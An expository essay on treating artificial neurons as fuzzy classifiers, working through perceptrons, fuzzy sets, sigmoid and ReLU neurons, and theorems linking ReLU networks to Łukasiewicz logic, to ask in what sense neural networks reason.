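# Neurons as fuzzy classifiers and the question of whether neural networks reason

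## The question and the terms it needs

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function made up of many small units called neurons, after the cells of the brain. Each neuron multiplies its input numbers by weights, adds up the results and passes the total through a simple nonlinear function. The large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are networks of this kind, with billions of weights. People often think of a neuron as a classifier whose output shows the degree to which the input has some property, such as whether a patch of an image contains a vertical edge or a sentence is in French. Later neurons take these outputs as their input, so they classify the results of earlier classifications. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists disagree over whether such a network can reason, and they often mean different things by "reason".

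The question has become harder to dismiss because networks now solve problems that people solve by reasoning. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved a conjecture of the mathematician Paul Erdős. The conjecture concerns a problem he posed in 1946, which asks how many pairs among $n$ points on a flat surface can be exactly distance 1 apart. A row of evenly spaced points gives $n-1$ pairs, a square grid gives about $2n$, and a suitably rescaled grid gives slightly more. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could give many more pairs than the rescaled grid. The model's proof constructs, for infinitely many values of $n$, arrangements with at least $n^{1+\delta}$ pairs for some fixed $\delta$ above zero. It uses tools from algebraic number theory, a branch of mathematics that few people had connected with the problem. OpenAI says the model was a general-purpose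 one without special training for mathematics. Outside mathematicians checked the proof.

If a human had found that argument, people would say she had reasoned her way to it. But the network found it using only multiplication, addition and a few simple nonlinear functions, repeated an enormous number of times.

### The parts of a network and of a language model

A weight sets how much one input counts towards a neuron's response. A large positive weight makes the input count strongly in favour of a response, and a negative weight makes it count against one. The bias is a number the neuron adds regardless of the input, and it sets how strong the evidence must be for the neuron to respond. The neuron's output is called its activation. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the previous layer's activations as its input. A forward pass is one run of an input through all the layers.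 The nonlinear function is simple, but without it any stack of layers would be equivalent to a single weighted sum.

The weights start as random numbers, and a training program adjusts them. It runs an example through the network, measures how far the output is from the desired one, calculates whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower that error, and moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. After a great many repetitions, the network can do the task. Its designers then have a very long list of numbers, but no labels showing what each neuron responds to.

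A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a text, one forward pass yields a probability for every token that could come next; the system picks one, appends it to the text and runs again. Nearly all current language models are transformers, and the layers of a transformer have two parts. Attention moves information between positions in the text, for instance from a name to the "she" that refers to it ten words later. Feed-forward neurons then transform the information at each position separately. (Attention stretches the description of a network as weighted sums a little. It also forms weighted sums, but it computes the weights afresh from the text at hand, whereas the feed-forward neurons use weights that stay the same after training.)

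A chain of thought is the intermediate text that a language model writes before its answer. Each token becomes input for the forward passes that follow, so later steps can use partial results in the text. A reasoning model is a language model trained, usually by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a reward for good results), to write a long chain of thought before answering.

### Logic or classification

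McCulloch and Pitts (1943), in *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, described neurons as doing logic. A nerve cell either fires or stays silent, so they treated each firing as a proposition that is either true or false, roughly "the stimulus that suffices to excite this cell has just occurred". In their model, a cell fires when enough of its excitatory inputs are active at once and none of its inhibitory inputs is. A cell with excitatory inputs A and B computes "A or B" if one active input is enough to fire it, and "A and B" if it needs both. If A excites the cell and B inhibits it, the cell computes "A and not B".

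They used an odd fact about the skin to show how such cells combine. A cold object feels warm if it touches the skin only for a moment, but feels only cold if it stays. Their net for this has a relay cell, which fires one step after the cold receptor does and so records that there was cold a moment ago. Another cell fires if the relay is active and the cold receptor is silent, which means that the cold has just stopped. The cell for felt warmth fires if either this cell or the heat receptor is active. The cell for felt cold fires if the relay and the cold receptor are both active. So a net of half a dozen units already contains intermediate results, each with a meaning that can be stated in a sentence.

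McCulloch and Pitts proved that for any net without loops, one can write a logical formula for when each neuron fires, and that for any formula of a suitable kind, one can build a net. The formula must be false when all its elementary parts are false, because a cell cannot fire if none of its inputs do. From this they concluded that in psychology "the fundamental relations are those of two-valued logic", which goes well beyond the proof. The theorems establish that threshold units are sufficient for logic, but not that any particular brain or trained network has an arrangement a logician would recognise. McCulloch and Pitts also assumed that connections never change. They replaced a net that learns with a fixed net that behaves the same way, though neither of them considered this an explanation of learning. In practice, somebody had to know the formula first and then draw the wiring diagram.

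Frank Rosenblatt thought this was the wrong place to start. He argued that the brain's wiring differs between organisms and is largely random at birth, so a theory that needs an exact wiring diagram cannot be a theory of brains. *The Perceptron* (Rosenblatt, 1958) therefore uses probability theory instead of symbolic logic. His perceptron has an artificial retina whose points connect at random to a set of association units. Each association unit fires if its excitation minus its inhibition reaches a threshold, and the association units drive a few response units. Experience changes how strongly each association unit affects the responses. In the version with reward and punishment, the active units behind a response gain strength after a reward and lose it after a punishment. Over many examples, the perceptron comes to respond differently to different classes of stimuli.

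The perceptron is a classifier that learns its classes from examples. Rosenblatt predicted that it would classify unfamiliar stimuli correctly more often than chance, as long as stimuli in the same class activated similar sets of units. He also noted that seven response pairs, for simple properties such as dark or light and tall or short, are enough to tell 100 kinds of stimulus apart.

Rosenblatt acknowledged the perceptron's limits. It could learn to follow the command "Name the object on the left", but "Name the object left of the square" was in general too difficult because the right answer depends on a relation between two objects. He suspected that relations would need a system more advanced in principle. This limit does not automatically apply to present networks, which have many layers of trained weights, while his machine had one. But doubts about classification as a basis for thought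 have centered on relations ever since.

Within fifteen years, much the same threshold unit had served as an element of logic and as a sorter of patterns. The two descriptions overlap, because a cell that computes "A and B" also sorts its inputs into two classes, the cases where both are active and all the rest. The main difference was that McCulloch and Pitts's networks got their structure from a designer who knew the formula, while Rosenblatt's got it from examples.

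### Classes without sharp edges

The units in both of these models fire or stay silent, while most neurons in present networks output graded numbers. Lotfi Zadeh, an electrical engineer at Berkeley, introduced a mathematics for graded classes in *Fuzzy Sets* (1965). He pointed out that many of the classes people think with, such as tall men, have no exact criterion of membership. An ordinary set of tall men would need a cut-off at, say, 185 centimetres, which would exclude a man half a centimetre shorter. A fuzzy set gives every man a membership degree from 0 to 1, for example 0.1 at 170 centimetres, 0.5 at 180 and 0.95 at 195. Zadeh conceded that the choice of these degrees is subjective, though the function is precise once chosen. For the class of numbers much greater than 1, he proposed 0.2 for the number 10 and 0.95 for 100. An ordinary set is the special case in which only the degrees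 0 and 1 occur.

A membership degree measures how well a term fits something, but it is easy to confuse with a probability. If a man is known to be exactly 180 centimetres tall, the degree of 0.5 measures only how well the word "tall" fits him. A probability of 0.5 that an unseen man is taller than 185 centimetres reflects ignorance of his height, which measuring him would remove. Zadeh insisted on this difference and called his notion entirely nonstatistical.

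A fuzzy classifier is a function that takes an input and returns a membership degree. A neuron whose activation always lies between 0 and 1 fits this definition, and neurons with a wider range of activations fit it after rescaling. The all-or-none cell of 1943 is the limiting case, where membership is either 0 or 1. Zadeh also extended the operations on ordinary sets that correspond to "and", "or" and "not" to fuzzy sets, so a network that classifies by degrees may still be doing logic.

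### Three senses of "reason"

Ordinary descriptions of reasoning tend to combine several requirements. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes reasoning as reaching a sound conclusion through linked intermediate steps, each of which follows logically from others. The essay also recalls how quickly opinion has changed. Researchers at Apple reported that the accuracy of reasoning models collapsed completely under surprisingly simple conditions, and then such models reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Both findings are about the models' answers, but the definition also covers the steps used to reach them.

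In the behavioural sense, a system reasons if it reliably gives the answers that good reasoning would give, including on new problems. Requiring new problems rules out a student who has memorised the answer key. Good tests can show whether a system reasons in this sense, without anyone examining its internal workings. Formal proofs are about the strictest test there is. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem about prime numbers, which he had produced with the company's model Claude. The proof is written in Lean, a language whose software checks that every step follows. Reports on its status conflict. According to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026), no outside team had yet reported confirming that the formal statement in the code is the Riemann hypothesis,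 but Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Lean community confirmed this within a day. Even if the proof stands, Lean checks the steps in the file, which may not be the steps the network took to produce them.

In the process sense, a system reasons if it reaches its answer through intermediate results that represent premises and cause the conclusion. To establish this, researchers have to look inside the system and, ideally, change one of the intermediate results to see whether the conclusion changes to match.

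The person-level sense is stricter still. In this sense, reasoning is a thinker's own act of drawing a conclusion because the premises seem to support it. A woman looks out at wet streets and concludes that it has rained. She can give her reason, and she may withdraw the conclusion if a neighbour mentions the street-cleaning lorry. Her visual system also produced many intermediate results to turn light into the sight of a wet street, but none of them was a conclusion she drew, and most people would not call them her reasoning.

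A pocket calculator shows that a machine can reason in one of these senses and not in another. Given 17 × 24, it displays 408, and it is just as accurate on multiplications nobody has typed in before. Within arithmetic, it meets the behavioural standard about as well as anything could. Whether it meets the process standard depends on how it is built. A calculator that works out 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68 and then adds them meets it, because its intermediate results stand for quantities and produce the answer. One that looks up each answer in a stored table does not, though a user couldn't tell the difference. Few people would say that either machine accepts 408 because something seems to support it.

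A chess program can fail where the calculator succeeds. A crude one might consider each of its possible moves and each reply, count the pieces left on the board in every case, and play the move with the best guaranteed count. It chooses using intermediate results about what would happen after each move, and a change in one of them can change its choice. This is at least a fair candidate for reasoning in the process sense. But the program will take a pawn even when that leads to its being checkmated three moves later, and it will do so game after game, so in the behavioural sense it reasons badly or not at all. People can also reason at the person level and reach a wrong conclusion. For example, a gambler who wrongly concludes after five reds in a row that black is due has still drawn his own conclusion from premises that seem to him to support it.

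People arguing about language models often switch between these senses without saying so. One person cites the Erdős proof, which is evidence about behaviour. Another replies that the network only multiplies and adds. That reply is about the process, but it settles little by itself, since the calculator that sums its partial products is made only of switches. The objection that there is no thinker to draw the conclusion is about the person level, and it could be correct even if the model's proofs were flawless and every intermediate result were in place.

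## How a single neuron sorts its inputs by degree

A neuron with inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$ computes

$$y = f(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b),$$

or $y = f(w \cdot x + b)$ for short, where the $w$s are its weights, $b$ is its bias and $f$ is its nonlinear function. The expression in brackets is a single number, the total, and $f$ turns it into the activation. Many older networks use the sigmoid, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. This is an S-shaped curve that stays close to 0 for very negative totals, passes through 0.5 at a total of zero and approaches 1 for large ones. Its output always lies between 0 and 1, so a sigmoid neuron is a fuzzy classifier without any rescaling.

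Imagine a neuron that responds to birds. Its three inputs are the degrees to which an animal in a picture has feathers, wings and fur. The weights are 4 for feathers, 3 for wings and −5 for fur, and the bias is −4. For an animal with degrees of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, the total is

$$4(0.9) + 3(0.8) - 5(0.1) - 4 = 1.5,$$

and the sigmoid turns this into about 0.82. If the degree for feathers drops to 0.1 and the rest stays the same, the total is −1.7 and the output about 0.15.

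With a bias of −4, the output rises above 0.5 only when the evidence for a bird outweighs the evidence against by more than 4. Feathers alone, at full degree, bring the output to exactly 0.5. A plucked chicken, with wings but neither feathers nor fur, gets 0.27. A bat also has wings, but its fur lowers the total to −6 and the output to about 0.002.

### The boundary and its steepness

The neuron's boundary is the set of inputs for which the total is exactly zero. For animals without fur, the bird neuron's boundary is the straight line on which 4 × feathers + 3 × wings = 4. With fur as a third input, the boundary is a plane, and with more inputs it is a hyperplane, defined by the same kind of equation. The neuron outputs more than 0.5 for inputs on one side of the boundary and less than 0.5 for inputs on the other. The total is proportional to an input's distance from the boundary, so two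 very different animals at the same distance on the same side get the same output. A single neuron cannot separate every class from the rest of its inputs. For example, it cannot compute exclusive-or, because no flat boundary separates the cases of "one or the other but not both" from the others.

The size of the weights determines how gradual the boundary is. Multiplying all three weights and the bias by ten leaves the boundary where it was, but the totals for the two example animals become 15 and −17, and the outputs are within a millionth of 1 and 0. The neuron is then practically the all-or-none cell of McCulloch and Pitts. Dividing them by ten instead gives outputs of 0.54 and 0.46, so the neuron barely distinguishes the two animals.

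### Graded "and", "or", "not" and "at least k"

A neuron with two inputs, weights of 10 and a bias of −15 computes a soft "and". If both inputs are 1, the total is 5 and the output is 0.993. If only one is 1, the total is −5 and the output is 0.007. Changing the bias to −5 makes it a soft "or", since a single input of 1 then brings the total to 5. A neuron with one input, a weight of −10 and a bias of 5 computes a soft "not". As in McCulloch and Pitts's cells, "and" differs from "or" only in its higher threshold, and neurons with more inputs can have thresholds in between. With five inputs, weights of 10 and a bias of −25, the neuron responds when at least three inputs are on.

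Duch (2004) points out in *Uncertainty of data, fuzzy membership functions, and multi-layer perceptrons* that medical textbooks are full of such rules. For example, a diagnosis follows if a patient has at least three of five symptoms. The symptoms, such as high fever or high blood pressure, are often matters of degree. If a patient has the five symptoms to degrees of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the neuron's total is 2 and its output is 0.88. The weights start out equal, and training can then adjust them so that, for example, blood pressure counts more than cholesterol.

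A doctor might object that this neuron gives the same output for a patient with all five symptoms to a degree of 0.6 as for a patient with three full-blown symptoms and no others. Both sets of degrees add up to 3, and a neuron's output depends only on the sum, so a lot of weak evidence can always substitute for a little strong evidence. That is sometimes desirable, but the ordinary meaning of "at least three symptoms" does not allow this substitution.

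### Which fuzzy "and" a neuron can compute

When every input is 0 or 1, these neurons give the right answer to within 0.007. For inputs in between, the right answer is less clear. Zadeh took the smaller of two membership degrees for "and", the larger for "or", and 1 minus the degree for "not". He compared "and" to two sieves, one below the other, where the finer mesh limits what gets through. He also defined an algebraic product, which multiplies the degrees. All of these definitions agree with ordinary logic at 0 and 1.

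Alvarez, Urenda and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Fast and Understandable Computations*, worked out which versions a single neuron can compute exactly. They ask little of a fuzzy "and": the order of the inputs must not matter, "false and B" must have degree 0, and "true and B" must have the same degree as B. The proof is short. Since the order does not matter, the two weights must be equal, so the output depends only on the sum $a+b$. If $a$ is 0, the output must be 0 whatever $b$ is, so every sum from 0 to 1 gives 0. If $a$ is 1, the output must be $b$, so a sum of $1+b$ gives $b$. Only one function does both:

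$$\max(0,\ a+b-1).$$

The same argument leaves $\min(a+b,\ 1)$ as the only "or".

The proof also shows that the neuron's nonlinear function must be the rectified linear function, or ReLU, up to linear adjustments before and after it. ReLU is $\max(0, z)$, which leaves positive totals unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. Deep networks adopted ReLU in place of the sigmoid. A ReLU neuron with two weights of 1 and a bias of −1 computes the "and" directly. For the "or", a ReLU neuron computes $\max(0, 1-a-b)$, the degree to which neither input holds, and the next layer subtracts this from 1. No sigmoid neuron meets the conditions exactly. For instance, the soft "and" with weights of 10 turns "true" and 0.8 into 0.95, where a fuzzy "and" must give 0.8.

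The three versions of "and" can differ a great deal:

| Degrees combined | The neuron's "and" | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.72 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| ten degrees of 0.9 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.9 |

The neuron's version of "and" is the strictest because it adds up the shortfalls of all its inputs. If ten conditions each hold to a degree of 0.9, their shortfalls add up to 1 and the output is 0. To combine many nearly true conditions, a neuron therefore needs either inputs very close to 1 or a lower threshold, and with a lower threshold it no longer computes a strict "and".

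A little extra computation removes this narrow limit. Alvarez and colleagues show that one ReLU neuron and a subtraction can compute the minimum of $a$ and $b$ as $b - \max(0,\ b-a)$. Two full layers can approximate practically any "and" or "or" as closely as desired, if each neuron's nonlinear function can be chosen freely.

### Membership, probability or strength of match

The bird neuron's output of 0.82 could mean that the animal is a fairly good example of a bird. It could also mean that an animal with these inputs has an 82 per cent chance of being a bird. Or it could just measure how well the inputs fit the pattern of weights. People use all three readings, often without distinguishing them.

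James Bezdek, a specialist in fuzzy pattern recognition, illustrated Zadeh's distinction between degree of membership and probability with a story retold in the course notes *Relationship of fuzzy classifiers to statistical classifiers and neural classifiers*. Somebody dying of thirst in the desert finds two bottles. One label gives the liquid a membership of 0.9 in the class of non-poisonous drinking water, and the other gives a 90 per cent probability of pure drinking water and 10 per cent of poison. The first bottle might hold swamp water, which is unpleasant but safe. The second has a one in ten chance of killing the drinker. Woodall and Davis (1994), in *Comments on "Editorial"*, replied that probability can play a role much closer to that of membership than the story suggests, which weakens the argument for having both. For instance, the first bottle could be labelled with the probability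 that a randomly chosen person would call its contents drinkable. But that is the probability of a different event from the one on the second label, so the story is still a useful warning against confusing the two labels.

Fuzzy degrees and probabilities also combine differently. Fuzzy logic computes the degree of "A and B" from the degrees of A and B alone. Probabilities need more information. As Cintula, Fermüller and Noguera (2021) explain in *Notes to Fuzzy Logic*, the chance of sunshine at noon and rain at midnight depends on how the two are connected, as well as on the chance of each. If A has a probability of 0.9 and B of 0.8, the probability of both can range from 0.7, if they overlap as little as possible, to 0.8, if B never happens without A. It is 0.72 if they are independent. These are the same three numbers as in the first row of the table. So each fuzzy "and" amounts to a fixed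 assumption about overlap, and a single ReLU neuron computes the "and" that corresponds to the least possible overlap.

Still, a sigmoid neuron can compute a genuine probability under the right conditions. McClelland (2013), in *Integrating probabilistic models of perception and interactive neural networks*, derives these conditions from Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence. The rule is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. One multiplies the prior odds, meaning the odds before any evidence, by a likelihood ratio for each piece of evidence. This ratio is how many times more common the evidence is when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. Taking logarithms turns the multiplications into additions, which a neuron can perform. If the neuron's bias is the logarithm of the prior odds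 and each weight is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, its total is the updated log odds, which the sigmoid converts into a probability.

On this reading, the bird neuron's bias of −4 means that the odds that an animal is a bird start at about 1 to 55. The weight of 4 means that feathers are about 55 times as common among birds as among other animals, so seeing feathers makes the odds even. Wings are about 20 times as common among birds, and seeing them as well raises the odds to 20 to 1, a probability of 95 per cent.

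The derivation requires the pieces of evidence to be independent once one knows whether the animal is a bird. Otherwise the neuron counts the same evidence twice. If it had a fourth input for plumage, also with a weight of 4, its output for a feathered animal would rise from 50 to 98 per cent even though the extra input added no new information. McClelland admits that the assumption is unlikely to be exactly true, and suggests treating evidence that usually occurs together as a single piece. Training can also help, for example by dividing the weight between the two duplicates. In the simulations in *Probability matching in perceptrons* (2017), perceptrons matched the probability of a reward very accurately when the cues were independent.

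The derivation also assumes that each piece of evidence is either present or missing. An input of 0 means there is no information, so "has no wings" would need its own input. An input of 0.9 for feathers adds nine tenths of the weight, which is sensible enough, but nothing in the derivation justifies it. McClelland recounts that modellers originally chose this function because it gives graded outputs and has a slope everywhere, and that they noticed its connection with probability only later.

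The third reading, strength of match, assumes the least. The weights 4, 3 and −5 are a kind of template, and the weighted sum is large when the inputs with positive weights are high and the input with a negative weight is low. This holds for any neuron of this form, however it was trained. A probability reading is most plausible for an output neuron that learned from examples labelled "bird" or "not a bird", since training then pushes its output towards the actual frequencies. Neurons in the middle of a network have no such labels, so strength of match is the safe reading for them. Calling that strength a membership degree adds the claim that the template describes a class.

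### A sharp rule with uncertain inputs

Membership and probability coincide in one case, which Duch uses to explain where the sigmoid comes from. Suppose a cinema admits only people who are at least 16. The rule is sharp, but the person at the door can only estimate ages, with a bell-shaped error that has a standard deviation of two years. Someone who looks 16 then has a 0.5 probability of being old enough, someone who looks 17 has a probability of about 0.69, and someone who looks 20 about 0.98. Plotted against apparent age, these probabilities form an S-shaped curve. A suitably scaled sigmoid stays within about one percentage point of this curve. If the error were spread evenly over a fixed range, the curve would be a straight ramp from 0 to 1.

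The same argument applies to a neuron with many inputs. Each input may have its own kind of error, but the error of their weighted sum tends towards a bell shape, so the sigmoid is again a good approximation. A sigmoid neuron is therefore equivalent to a sharp threshold on somewhat uncertain inputs. Larger weights correspond to less uncertainty, so making the bird neuron's weights ten times as large is equivalent to applying the same sharp rule to inputs known ten times as precisely.

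Duch tested this on data from a personality test, with about 1,600 cases for each sex that psychologists had sorted into 27 or 28 classes. One set of sharp rules agreed with the psychologists in 95 per cent of cases, and assuming an input error of a little over 1 per cent raised the agreement by about 2.5 per cent. Softening the rules does not always help. In data on two types of leukaemia, a sharp threshold on the activity of a single gene misclassified 3 of 34 test samples, and no assumed input error reduced that number.

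The equivalence is mathematical, and it does not show that a trained neuron's inputs are uncertain or that the class behind its output is sharp. It also does not apply to Zadeh's tall men, since a man can be a borderline case of "tall" even when his height is measured without error. A sigmoid neuron gives the same output for a borderline case seen clearly as for a clear case seen through blur, so a researcher cannot distinguish the two from its activation alone.

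### Where the reading strains

A ReLU output has no upper limit, so it can't be used directly as a membership degree. With ReLU, the bird neuron would output 1.5 for the first animal and 0 for the second animal, the plucked chicken, and the bat, because ReLU outputs 0 for everything below the threshold. The outputs can be divided by the largest one observed, but that maximum depends on which pictures were tested.

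A ReLU neuron's activation value, such as 1.5, depends partly on an arbitrary choice of scale. Doubling the neuron's incoming weights and bias doubles its activation, and halving its outgoing weights cancels the change exactly. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) gives the algebra, which works for any positive factor. The factor can differ for every neuron between input and output (*Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks*, 2026), so a network has infinitely many versions that behave identically but have different activations. An activation of 3 in one neuron is therefore not necessarily a stronger response than an activation of 1 in another. Rescaling doesn't change a single neuron's boundary, its ranking of inputs, or the ratio between its activations for two inputs. That is enough for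 activation to represent strength of match, but a membership degree also requires someone to decide what counts as 1.

The formula simplifies the neurons in many current language models. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) describes the gated neurons used in Llama, OLMo and Gemma. A gated neuron computes two weighted sums of the same inputs, applies a smooth variant of the ReLU to one, and multiplies the result by the other. It has two boundaries instead of one, and its output can be negative, unlike a membership degree.

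Another difficulty is that the example supplied the label "bird", while training can produce any boundary that reduces the network's error, whether or not people have a word for what lies on one side of it. Duch concedes that a weighted combination of inputs "may not have sense, except for providing some discriminating hyperplanes". He expects better results when all the inputs are of the same kind, or after somebody has removed the less important connections. The neurons of a large trained network usually have thousands of inputs of different kinds, and many respond strongly to several unrelated things.

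## Reading a whole network as a formula of fuzzy logic

A single neuron cannot compute exclusive-or, "one or the other but not both". Suppose a neuron has weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ and bias $c$, and responds when the sum of its weighted inputs and bias is above zero. To compute exclusive-or, it must not respond when both inputs are 0, so $c \le 0$, or when both are 1, so $w_1 + w_2 + c \le 0$. It must respond when only one input is 1, so $w_1 + c > 0$ and $w_2 + c > 0$. Adding the first two conditions gives $w_1 + w_2 + 2c \le 0$, but adding the last two gives $w_1 + w_2 + 2c > 0$, so no choice of weights and bias satisfies all four.

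Exclusive-or is the smallest case of parity, the question of whether an odd number of inputs is on. In their 1969 book *Perceptrons*, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved the much more general result that a machine like Rosenblatt's can compute parity only if at least one of its association units receives input from every point of the retina. If each unit receives only part of the picture, adding more units doesn't help, because the machine has only one layer of trained weights to combine their outputs.

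### Exclusive-or in two layers

With a second layer, the problem has an easy solution. For inputs $a$ and $b$ between 0 and 1, let

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(a+b), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-1), \qquad y = h_1 - 2h_2.$$

If both inputs are 0, then $h_1$, $h_2$ and the output are all 0. If exactly one input is 1, then $h_1$ is 1, $h_2$ is 0 and the output is 1. If both are 1, then $h_1$ is 2, $h_2$ is 1 and the output is 0.

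The same network also gives an answer for inputs in between, and that answer is the truth value of a formula. The formula is "(a or b) and not (a and b)", in the logic that the Polish logicians Jan Łukasiewicz and Alfred Tarski published in 1930, with truth values anywhere from 0 to 1. Its "and" is $\max(0, a+b-1)$ and its "or" is $\min(a+b, 1)$, the only versions that a single neuron can compute exactly. So $h_2$ is the truth value of "a and b". Subtracting $h_2$ from $h_1$ caps the sum at 1, which gives "a or b". In this logic "A and not B" has the value $\max(0, A-B)$, so the last step is to subtract "a and b" from "a or b":

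$$(h_1 - h_2) - h_2 = h_1 - 2h_2.$$

For $a = 0.9$ and $b = 0.2$, the network computes $h_1 = 1.1$, $h_2 = 0.1$ and $y = 1.1 - 0.2 = 0.9$. In the formula, "a or b" is 1, "a and b" is 0.1, its negation is 0.9, and the "and" of 1 and 0.9 is 0.9. The same formula would give 0.8 with Zadeh's minimum and maximum, and about 0.75 with products. The network therefore matches Łukasiewicz's logic in particular.

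The formula matches the network's output exactly, but it matches the neurons inside less closely. No neuron holds the value of "a or b". The closest is $h_1$, but its activation of 1.1 is not a truth value, and the weight of −2 both caps the "or" and subtracts the "and". The formula also behaves strangely for borderline inputs, since it makes "exactly one of them" completely true when $a$ and $b$ are both half true.

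Another small network computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b) + \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a)$, which corresponds to "(a and not b) or (b and not a)". In ordinary logic this is another way of writing exclusive-or, and the two networks agree whenever the inputs are 0 or 1. But the new one gives 0.7 for inputs of 0.9 and 0.2, and 0 for two inputs of 0.5. If a network is trained only on inputs of 0 or 1, the examples don't determine which of these fuzzy formulas it computes.

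### From one network to all of them

Every formula of Łukasiewicz logic can be written using only a constant for "false" and the connective "if A, then B", whose truth value is $\min(1,\ 1-A+B)$. This value is 1 if B is at least as true as A, and otherwise 1 minus the difference between them. "Not A" is then "if A, then false", and "A or B" is "if not A, then B". The value of the conditional equals $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(A-B)$, which takes two neurons to compute. Since formulas are built by nesting conditionals, stacking these pairs of neurons gives a network for any formula.

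Going from networks to formulas is harder. In 1951 Robert McNaughton proved that the formulas of this logic express exactly the continuous functions with inputs and outputs between 0 and 1 that consist of finitely many linear pieces with whole-number coefficients. Exclusive-or has two such pieces, $a+b$ and $2-a-b$. No formula can halve an input, because that needs a coefficient of ½. McNaughton's theorem connects the logic to networks that have whole-number weights and cut off each total at 0 and 1.

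*Neural networks as fuzzy logic formulas* (Heiman, Kuusisto and Turunen, 2026) describes how later work relaxed these restrictions. In 1998, Castro and Trillas described networks with arbitrary real weights using squashed and added-up propositions of Łukasiewicz logic. Heiman and colleagues do not consider this quite a straightforward logical description. In 2005, Amato, Di Nola and Gerla extended McNaughton's correspondence to fractional weights by enriching the logic, but their networks still kept every activation between 0 and 1.

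Heiman and colleagues drop that limit. They consider ordinary feedforward ReLU networks whose weights and biases are rational numbers (fractions of whole numbers) and whose activations can be any size. They prove that these networks have the same expressive power, up to scaling, as Rational Pavelka Logic. This is Łukasiewicz logic with an added constant for every rational number between 0 and 1, so it contains, for example, a formula whose truth value is always 0.3.

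"The same expressive power up to scaling" means two things. For every formula, there is a network that outputs exactly its truth value. And for every network and every limit on the size of its inputs, there is a formula that gives the network's output after a fixed conversion. The conversion is necessary because an activation can be 40 or −7 and a truth value cannot. One picks a number $k$ large enough that nothing in the calculation leaves the range from $-k$ to $k$, and represents each number $x$ by the truth value

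$$\frac{k+x}{2k}.$$

If $k$ is 10, the number 3 becomes the truth value 0.65 and −5 becomes 0.25. Their sum, −2, should become 0.4. Adding the truth values directly would give 0.9, so the formula first subtracts 0.25 from each, leaving 0.4 and 0, which add up to 0.4. ReLU turns −2 into 0, and the formula matches this by replacing any truth value below 0.5 with 0.5. To multiply a value by a weight of 3, the formula adds three copies of it. The translation handles fractional weights by multiplying everything by a common denominator and adjusting the scale.

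After this conversion, an activation of 0 has the truth value 0.5, so if a bird neuron is silent for a bat, its formula would be half true of the bat. The truth values now encode numbers, not the degree to which an animal is a bird.

The code is also the reason the extra constants are needed. Suppose plain Łukasiewicz logic had a formula for $x + y$ under this conversion. Negating a truth value negates the number it represents, so replacing "y" with "not x" would produce a formula for $x - x$, which is always 0. Since 0 is represented by the truth value 0.5, the formula would always have that value. But by McNaughton's theorem, no formula of the plain logic has a constant value other than 0 or 1. Exclusive-or doesn't have this problem because its inputs and output are already truth values.

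The restriction to rational weights hardly matters in practice, since computers store weights as rational numbers. The restriction to plain ReLU networks matters more. Heiman and colleagues also show that networks that can multiply activations, as the gated neurons of current language models do, correspond to a logic with a product "and". But those neurons use a smooth variant of ReLU, and attention uses exponentials, so the theorems do not apply exactly to a whole language model.

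### Networks as lists of fuzzy rules

An older line of research compared networks with fuzzy rule systems, which engineers use to control machines. *A parameterized activation function for learning fuzzy logic operations* (Godfrey and Gashler, 2017) gives the example of a self-driving car with the rule "if the speed limit is low or traffic is dense, drive slowly". Membership functions turn measurements into degrees of membership, so that 100 km/h might count as moderate to degree 0.5 and fast to degree 0.8. Each rule then applies to the degree that its condition holds, and the system combines the rules' conclusions into one number, such as a target speed.

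In 1993 Jang and Sun showed that certain networks of radial basis units compute the same functions as such rule systems. Each unit responds most strongly to one particular input and less to inputs further from it. The equivalence holds if there is one unit per rule, each rule's conclusion is a fixed number, the membership functions within a rule are bell curves of the same width, "and" means multiplication, and the network and the rule system combine their results in the same way. Multiplying the bell curves for a rule's inputs then gives a single bell-shaped hill around one point, which is the same shape as a unit's response. Radial basis units differ from neurons that compare a weighted sum with a threshold.

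Four years later, Benítez, Castro and Requena found a version for networks with one hidden layer of sigmoid neurons and an output that simply adds up their weighted activations. Each hidden neuron becomes a rule. To split its weighted sum into a separate condition for every input, they had to introduce a new connective, which they called "interactive or". It combines degrees $a$ and $b$ into

$$\frac{ab}{ab + (1-a)(1-b)}.$$

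Two degrees of 0.9 combine to 0.99, while 0.9 and 0.2 combine to 0.69. An ordinary "or" is never less true than its truer part, so this is an "or" mainly in name. It is the rule for combining two independent pieces of evidence when the odds start out even, as one would expect from a neuron that adds log odds. The rules are exact, but a reader who takes "or" in its ordinary sense will misunderstand them.

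### What the equivalences leave open

The theorem of Heiman and colleagues applies to every network of the right type, whatever its weights. An untrained ReLU network with random weights corresponds to a formula of logic, even though its output is meaningless. A network that has merely memorised its training examples does too. So corresponding to a formula doesn't show that a network reasons.

Evaluating a formula is also different from deriving one formula from others. Evaluating "(a or b) and not (a and b)" means putting in values for $a$ and $b$ and calculating the result. Deriving $b$ from "a or b" and "not a" requires no values, because the conclusion holds whenever the premises are true. A forward pass evaluates the network's formula for one input but does not establish what follows from that formula in general.

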